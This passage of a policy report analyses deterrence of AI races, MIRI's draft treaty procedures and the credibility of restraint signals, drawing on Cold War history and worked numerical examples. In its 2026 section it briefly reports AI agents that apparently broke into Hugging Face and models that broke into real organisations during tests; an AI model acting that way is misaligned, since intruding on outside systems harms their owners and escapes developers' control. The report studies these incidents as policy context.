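Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state could tell who had attacked it, since AI might help an attacker imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because MAIM relies on the expectation that a dangerous project will fail, and a government can expect that without knowing who would be responsible.

This reply covers deterrence but leaves out escalation. A government that can't identify a saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country, or blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Secrecy also conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that early attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line, because a rival can't learn this from an attack it doesn't notice or can't connect to any state.

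The most serious objection to MAIM is that it would encourage states to strike early. Arnold describes a state reasoning that its rival will attack if it thinks the state is close, so the state must attack first. Each side knows that the other is thinking the same way, which adds to the pressure. The victim of an attack might also retaliate with much greater force. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible.

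Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that the pressure comes from the race itself. They think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost all hope of disrupting its rivals, and that a known ladder of smaller steps gives it an alternative. The two-period example partly supports them, since cheap sabotage made waiting better than war, but only while sabotage still worked. If the rival were about to protect its data centres completely, the declining state would again get 1.3 from fighting now and 1.2 from waiting, so the period just before the protection was finished would be the most dangerous.

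### Why this kind of deterrence may be temporary

MAIM depends on large, concentrated data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms, better chips and ways of training across many sites will eventually make these unnecessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes a month to train on 10,000 chips could be trained in the same time on about 370 of the same chips three years later, and a saboteur would have far more trouble finding them.

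The remaining large projects would also become harder to damage in secret. Governments would guard them more closely, and AI systems could find and repair weaknesses in their software. If cyberattacks and secret sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left. A government might then have to decide whether to fire on a rival's data centre based on a suspicion about what was happening inside.

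Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that MAIM works only if everyone involved believes in it. A government that did not regard advanced AI as a decisive weapon would see no reason to expect an attack, and might cross a line without knowing it existed.

They do not reject deterrence outright. A delay of a few years could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to negotiate, and an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war. They can't say which danger is greater. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the stand-off as a stage on the way to verified agreements, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether the stand-off would last long enough, and leave enough goodwill, for governments to reach one.

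### Enforcement in MIRI's draft agreement

In its critique of MAIM, MIRI recommends drawing the line much earlier, at something outsiders can monitor, such as the production of chips or their concentration in large clusters. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 does this. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and presumes that any unauthorised run over the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computing to train.

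Under the draft, a government that suspects a violation begins by asking for an explanation. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government can ask an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, for an inspection. The suspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

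These actions include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes. Under the draft, they are a last resort after trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a state may skip these steps in an emergency. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and a state may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate for it, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

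| | MAIM | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies force | A project that a rival sees as a bid for dominance | Credible evidence of a forbidden activity, such as an oversized training run |
| Who decides to act | The state that feels threatened | A member state, with or without the council's recommendation |
| What usually comes first | Spying, warnings and lesser sabotage | Questions, inspections and sanctions |
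| What limits the attack | The attacker's fear of escalation | Stated aims, conditions for stopping and a review |

The deadlines are short by the standards of arms control. If the council acted at once, a government could get an explanation and enter a suspected site in less than a week, whereas the dispute over special inspections in North Korea lasted twenty months. A week is also much shorter than the response windows in Gan's model, though 10,000 chips could finish a run at the draft's limit in about three days.

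### Whether an agreed procedure makes force less provocative

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Without a treaty, each government can choose the description that suits it, and a government whose data centre has just been attacked is unlikely to accept that the attack was self-defence. INSS notes that the international community has generally regarded preventive strikes as aggression, even when the attacker claimed to be defending itself.

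The questions and inspections in an agreed procedure could give an innocent state a chance to clear itself, so fewer attacks would rest on false alarms. The ban on overthrowing governments addresses the fear that made Saddam keep inspectors out of his palaces. An attacked government that wanted to avoid war could also tell its citizens that the attacker had followed rules their own country had signed.

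Other features would make an attack more provocative. A Protective Action would be intentional, and the required statement would make it public, both of which Dafoe and colleagues associate with provocation. Under the draft, attackers should limit harm to civilians, but only where practical. The draft's historical precedents are little reassurance, because neither Iran nor Iraq had promised to accept attacks without retaliating.

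The promise not to retaliate also has the commitment problem that can cause preventive war. A government makes the promise in peacetime, when it expects the clause to apply to someone else. After an attack, it would keep the promise only if retaliation would leave it worse off than restraint. The clause would change that calculation little, except that retaliating would also damage the government's reputation and the treaty.

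The procedure is weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council acts by consensus, so it could not approve an inspection of Chinese data centres if China objected. Presumably, it also could not condemn an American strike without American consent. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. The United States and China could, however, use the whole procedure against a smaller member and claim the treaty's authority. The draft also allows force against states that never joined, which have made no commitments about how they would respond.

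## Whether signals of restraint decide the outcome

A government can promise not to retaliate after an attack, or not to misuse what its inspectors learn, but an expansionist state would promise the same, so its rival learns little from the promise. A state can also give something up to show that it does not seek advantage. If the rival believes such a signal of restraint, it may fear enforcement powers less.

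### When a concession is believable

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that a concession should change a rival's mind when it is large enough that an expansionist state would not make it just to lull the other side, but small enough that a security-seeking state would. Both conditions can hold because the two kinds of state may value the same thing differently.

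Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state can scrap some of the tank units it might use in an attack, and that its rival will stop arming once it believes the state wants only security. If the rival stops arming, a security-seeking state gains 6 and an expansionist state, which could later catch the rival unprepared, gains 9. For each unit scrapped, the security-seeking state loses 1 in protection, while the expansionist state loses 3 because the unit might also have won it territory. The rival initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the state is expansionist.

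| Units scrapped | Net gain to a security-seeking state | Net gain to an expansionist state | Rival's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Still 40%, because either kind would do it |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 0% |
| 7 | −1 | −12 | Neither kind would do it |

A rival can tell the two kinds of state apart only by a concession of between three and six units. In practice, some expansionist states would miscalculate or gamble. If half of all expansionist states scrapped four units anyway, the rival's estimate of the chance that a state making this concession is expansionist would fall to 25% instead of zero.

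The range also depends on how much an expansionist state would gain by deceiving its rival. If catching the rival unprepared were worth 18, an expansionist state would be willing to scrap up to six units, as many as a security-seeking state would, and the rival could not tell from any concession which kind of state had made it. This is a serious problem for AI, where the fear is that a single successful breakout would be decisive.

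A security-seeking state may also doubt that anyone will believe it. If it thinks it has only an even chance of being believed, it will scrap at most three units, and a rival unaware of these doubts will probably dismiss the gesture as a trick. A small concession is therefore consistent with good intentions but weak evidence of them.

### Osgood's plan and the laboratory games

The psychologist Charles Osgood had earlier proposed a way for a frightened state to begin reducing tension. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government announces that it means to reduce tension, says what small step it will take and when, and then takes it without waiting for negotiations. It invites the rival to respond in kind but does not make that a condition.

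Osgood wanted each step to be easy to check and the steps to continue for a while even if the rival did nothing. If the rival reciprocated, the next steps could be riskier. The government would keep enough nuclear and conventional force to defend itself throughout. If the rival exploited a step, the government would respond firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

A series of small steps can be informative even if the first one isn't. Suppose the rival in the example relaxes only after the state has twice scrapped two units. An expansionist state would lose 12 over the series to gain 9, so it has no reason to start. If the rival takes advantage of the first step, a security-seeking state can stop there, having lost only 2.

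Psychologists tested Osgood's plan with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), Lindskold and Collins had volunteers play repeatedly against a programmed opponent. Volunteers cooperated more when the opponent followed the plan than when it copied their last move, mostly competed, or cooperated half the time.

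Restraint without any means of retaliation did badly. In *The Effectiveness of Pacifist Strategies in Bargaining Games* (1965), Gerald Shure and colleagues paired volunteers with an apparent opponent who refused on principle to hurt them, even when they could hurt him. Most volunteers kept trying to dominate him. Keeping a defence, as Osgood insisted, therefore seems to matter as much as making friendly gestures.

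These games are a favourable setting for restraint, because a player who trusts the wrong opponent loses only a few points and can defect in the next round. Under a cap on training runs, a government that trusted the wrong rival might learn of its mistake too late to respond. The games are therefore better evidence about small early steps, from which a government could recover if its rival cheated, than about suspending a whole AI programme.

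### Kennedy's test suspension

On 10 June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Amitai Etzioni's *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) traces the exchange that followed. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming Voice of America, and Nikita Khrushchev said his country had stopped producing strategic bombers. The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline. In July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August.

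By Kydd's standard this was a weak signal, because an expansionist state could have done the same. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, so it lost little by waiting. It could resume atmospheric tests if it chose, and it kept testing underground.

The Soviet Union could respond while giving up just as little, which probably helps explain why it did. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to want better relations with Washington. Nobody can say how much the speech added to these pressures. The change was narrow, since both countries kept enlarging their nuclear forces. Kennedy's restraint helped two governments that already wanted a limited deal reach one, but it did not persuade either that the other was harmless.

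### Gorbachev's moratorium and his later cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more at first and got less in return. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests, including underground ones, and Gorbachev extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. It said the Soviet Union had rushed through a series of tests beforehand, and the United States still needed to test to keep its arsenal reliable and develop new weapons.

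Gorbachev tried to make his halt to nuclear testing easier to verify. In 1986, with Soviet permission, American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, installed seismographs near the main Soviet test site. But Washington also objected that the Soviet Union could resume testing quickly, having lost some months of weapons research. Matching the halt would have meant giving up a programme the United States wanted, whereas Kennedy had asked Moscow for very little.

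Gorbachev's later concessions were harder to dismiss. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Soviet troops left Afghanistan by February 1989, and later that year Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

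Kydd treats these acts as costly signals that gradually persuaded Western leaders. A state planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep its forward tank divisions and the territory they stood on. Western governments could watch the units leave, and after 1989 the Soviet Union could not easily have sent them back. Still, the new George H. W. Bush administration spent its first months reviewing policy, and some officials suspected that Gorbachev only wanted time to recover.

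That suspicion was reasonable in 1988. The Soviet economy was struggling to support its forces, so even a government that still hoped to expand might have cut them. In the tank example, economic trouble makes scrapping a unit a smaller sacrifice for both kinds of state, so the act is weaker evidence of a state's intentions. The loss of Eastern Europe is much harder to explain this way, because an expansionist government would have been giving up its main gains.

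These cases suggest that how much a state gives up, and how permanently, matters most when it wants to change a rival's view of its aims. A smaller or more easily reversed concession can win a limited agreement if the rival already wants the deal and can reciprocate without giving up much. But three famous episodes can't firmly establish either point, and scholars chose them knowing how the Cold War ended.

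### Acts and words

Experiments can vary acts and words separately, which rarely happens in history. For *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) surveyed 813 people at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups in 2021, along with 551 members of the public. All read about an undemocratic country with a fast-growing economy that would probably be much more powerful in 25 years.

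Half of each sample read that the country followed international good practice in its foreign aid by coordinating with other donors, hiring local workers and publishing how it spent the money. The other half read that its aid mainly benefited wealthy elites. Separately, the researchers varied whether the country's leaders said in speeches that they were satisfied with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund or demanded more power in them. They then asked respondents whether the country was a threat to US national security and whether it would try to change international rules in ways that hurt the United States.

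In both samples, a country's good conduct generally reduced the sense of threat more than speeches expressing satisfaction did. Such speeches could reduce it substantially further when the country's conduct was also good. A government that shows restraint should therefore also explain it, as Osgood advised.

The results do not fit Kydd's model neatly. An expansionist state could easily follow good practice in foreign aid, so a wary observer should learn little from it. Powers and Strange raise the possibility of a "long con", in which a rising state behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. The respondents still found good aid practice reassuring. People may therefore believe signals that an expansionist state could easily send, which would make reassurance easier to achieve but less reliable. The survey was also about foreign aid, which is less threatening than a rival's advanced AI,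 so the results may not carry over to AI.

### What restraint adds to a threat

Restraint can reassure a frightened rival but encourage an ambitious one. Weisiger (2024) explains in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that seems too eager for arms control may convince its rival that it will make concessions elsewhere to get an agreement. In the earlier example, a threat against a rival of unknown aims lowered the chance of escalation by 0.3 (*a*) if the rival was expansionist and raised it by 0.2 (*b*) if the rival was seeking security.

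Suppose the government now makes the same threat but also shows restraint, for instance by suspending some of its own large training runs. The security-seeking state is less afraid, so *b* falls to 0.05. The expansionist state suspects weakness, so *a* falls to 0.2. The threat now reduces escalation by 0.2*q* − 0.05(1 − *q*), compared with 0.3*q* − 0.2(1 − *q*) for the threat alone. Restraint improves the result when

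0.25*q* − 0.05 > 0.5*q* − 0.2,

which means when *q*, the chance that the rival is expansionist, is below 0.6.

| Probability that the rival is expansionist | Chance of escalation with no threat | With a threat alone | With a threat and restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 30% | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 30% | 35% |

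Restraint therefore matters, but it does not decide the outcome alone. When *q* is below 0.2, the government does better not to threaten. Between 0.2 and 0.6, its best choice is a threat with restraint, and above 0.6 it is a threat alone. Two governments could make the same gesture of restraint with equal sincerity and get opposite results because they face different rivals.

The upper limit depends on how weak the gesture looks. If restraint left *a* at 0.3, it would improve on the threat alone whenever there was any chance that the rival sought only security. If it cut *a* to 0.1, it would help only when *q* was below about 0.43. Osgood requires the government to keep its defences and respond if the rival exploits its restraint, which is a way to keep *a* high.

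Restraint also makes the rival's response easier to interpret. In the original example, both kinds of state escalated 30% of the time after a threat, so the government learned nothing from escalation. With restraint, an expansionist state escalates 40% of the time and a security-seeking one 15%. If *q* started at 0.4, escalation would raise it to 0.64. A government that wants to learn which kind of rival it faces has a reason to show restraint even when the immediate benefit is small.

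### Company pauses and public appeals in 2026

In 2026 the main acts of restraint in AI came from companies. In July OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that after another incident in September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It later shelved the October release of a new model.

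Anthropic, a rival American company, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models had also broken into real organisations during tests.

Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said slowing down carried a real competitive disadvantage. But the pauses are weak evidence of whether the United States seeks dominance, because a company set on dominance would also stop a system that had escaped its control. A short pause also does little to reduce a leading country's advantage. If the American lead were six months, as in Gan's scenario, a two-week pause would use up at most about 8% of it.

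In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable for a company that fears less careful rivals, but it means Anthropic would pause when pausing set it back least, which is also when a rival would learn least from the pause.

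*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter asking Washington to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo, which published the paper, has an interest in the subject because it is a hardware company building a pilot system that reruns AI workloads to check them. The letter did not commit any signatory to slow down. Its value as a signal depends on whether Washington acts on it, because a leading country that paid for verification tools would make its own secret breakout harder.

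In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that Amodei also warned of a Chinese lead and urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

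Amodei may sincerely want both a slower race and an American lead, but a company that cared only about the lead could have made the same request. To a reader in Beijing, he was asking China to accept slower progress and fewer chips in return for evaluators China would not choose.

The American government did not take up the appeal. Donald Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Later that month he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A rival that watches the government more than the companies would have concluded that any pause was the companies' own decision and that Washington did not intend to enforce it.

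### How Chinese officials and experts responded

On the day of Trump's post, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" and said it would hamper sound global governance of AI. Two days later, Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported that Chinese experts argued both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. In their view, supporters of a slowdown hoped to preserve the American lead, and opponents hoped to extend it.

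A November editorial in the state-run newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported dialogue on AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-technology exports. This is roughly what we would expect from the aid experiment, in which friendly words did the most good when conduct matched them.

These responses are imperfect evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. State media repeat official positions, and a country that is behind has a reason to reject a slowdown whether or not it thinks the request is sincere. Fearon's argument about bargaining also applies, because China might accept limits on better terms.

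Chinese specialists were more specific after Amodei and Altman published further calls for caution on 30 November. The Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, from DonanımHaber, covers a forum in Hong Kong that week. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development came first, but he favoured restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

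Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that AI systems had already begun to help improve their successors. His concern overlaps with the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose for sabotage. So these specialists rejected a general slowdown while accepting that some kinds of system were dangerous. A signal of restraint aimed at those systems might be better received in China than one aimed at the overall pace of AI development.

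### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments did make one joint gesture at their September summit, where they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, apart from Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

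The first exchange took place just before the summit, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting gives the talks a regular place on the agenda, but either side can easily suspend them during a tariff dispute. The US Treasury leads the talks for Washington. It also directed and wrote the November rule on remote access to chips with the National Security Council, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Beijing therefore received an offer of dialogue and a new restriction from the same department.

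The second exchange was due in November, and a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. On 24 November a commentary, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the upcoming meeting discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

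It is unclear whether the meeting happened. In early December, Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that the dialogue's status was uncertain and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, had not visibly followed up on it at the Shenzhen summit. No results from a 27 November session seem to be public.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* had described the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the next step. If that meeting counts as the November exchange, its main result was the understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It adds that Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Neither government has explained how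 anyone would monitor the new understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

The incident channel could still prevent a mistaken escalation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass it on.

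However, a message that an attack was an accident is easy to send, and a deliberate attacker would send it too. The message would be more credible if the sender handed over records of what the agent had done or let the other side's engineers confirm that the agent had stopped. Either step would expose secrets, and Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The other side could also misread silence. Weisiger suggests that the more Americans stress the importance of a hotline, the more China can show resolve by refusing to answer it.

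### How the signals of 2026 compare

| Act | Cost to whoever made it | What a rival could check | How easily it could end | Government support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Lost training time and a delayed product | The missing product, but hardly the training | At once, if OpenAI judged its safeguards adequate | None as a national policy |
| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks of some risky work | Very little | At once | None as a national policy |
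| The July letter | Almost none | Only the request itself | It contained no commitment to slow down | It asked for support |
| Amodei's essay | Outside scrutiny of Anthropic | The presence of evaluators, but not their independence | By company decision | The president rejected new controls |
| The dialogue and incident channel | Little beyond officials' time | Whether meetings and notices occur | Either government could stop taking part | Both governments |

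None of these resembles the withdrawal of Soviet tank divisions. The companies gave something up by pausing, but the American government did not require the pauses and a foreign rival could barely observe them. Both governments supported the dialogue but gave up little by taking part. The dialogue is closest to the hotline of 1963, which was useful to two wary governments even though neither learned much from it about the other's aims.

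The truce over chips and minerals was arguably a stronger signal, because each government suspended measures that could hurt the other, and companies on both sides could see whether trade continued. But each also avoided retaliation by agreeing, so an expansionist state would probably have accepted the same bargain. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years. This was a weaker signal than the truce, because he proposed to sell the chips once they were no longer the most advanced, when selling them would reduce the American lead least.

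A government could send a more informative signal with methods that already exist. Suppose the United States shut down a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips for 90 days and let Chinese inspectors watch it through cameras. By the report's earlier arithmetic, the United States would give up nine million chip-days, enough for about thirty runs of 10²⁵ operations. It could not recover that computing time by switching the cluster back on.

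The shutdown would convince China only if a wider inventory of American chips showed that the work had not moved to another site. It would also have to be a bigger sacrifice than an expansionist United States would make to lull China, and nobody knows how big that is. A first shutdown of ten days would risk much less and, as Osgood proposed, the United States could extend it if China did the same.
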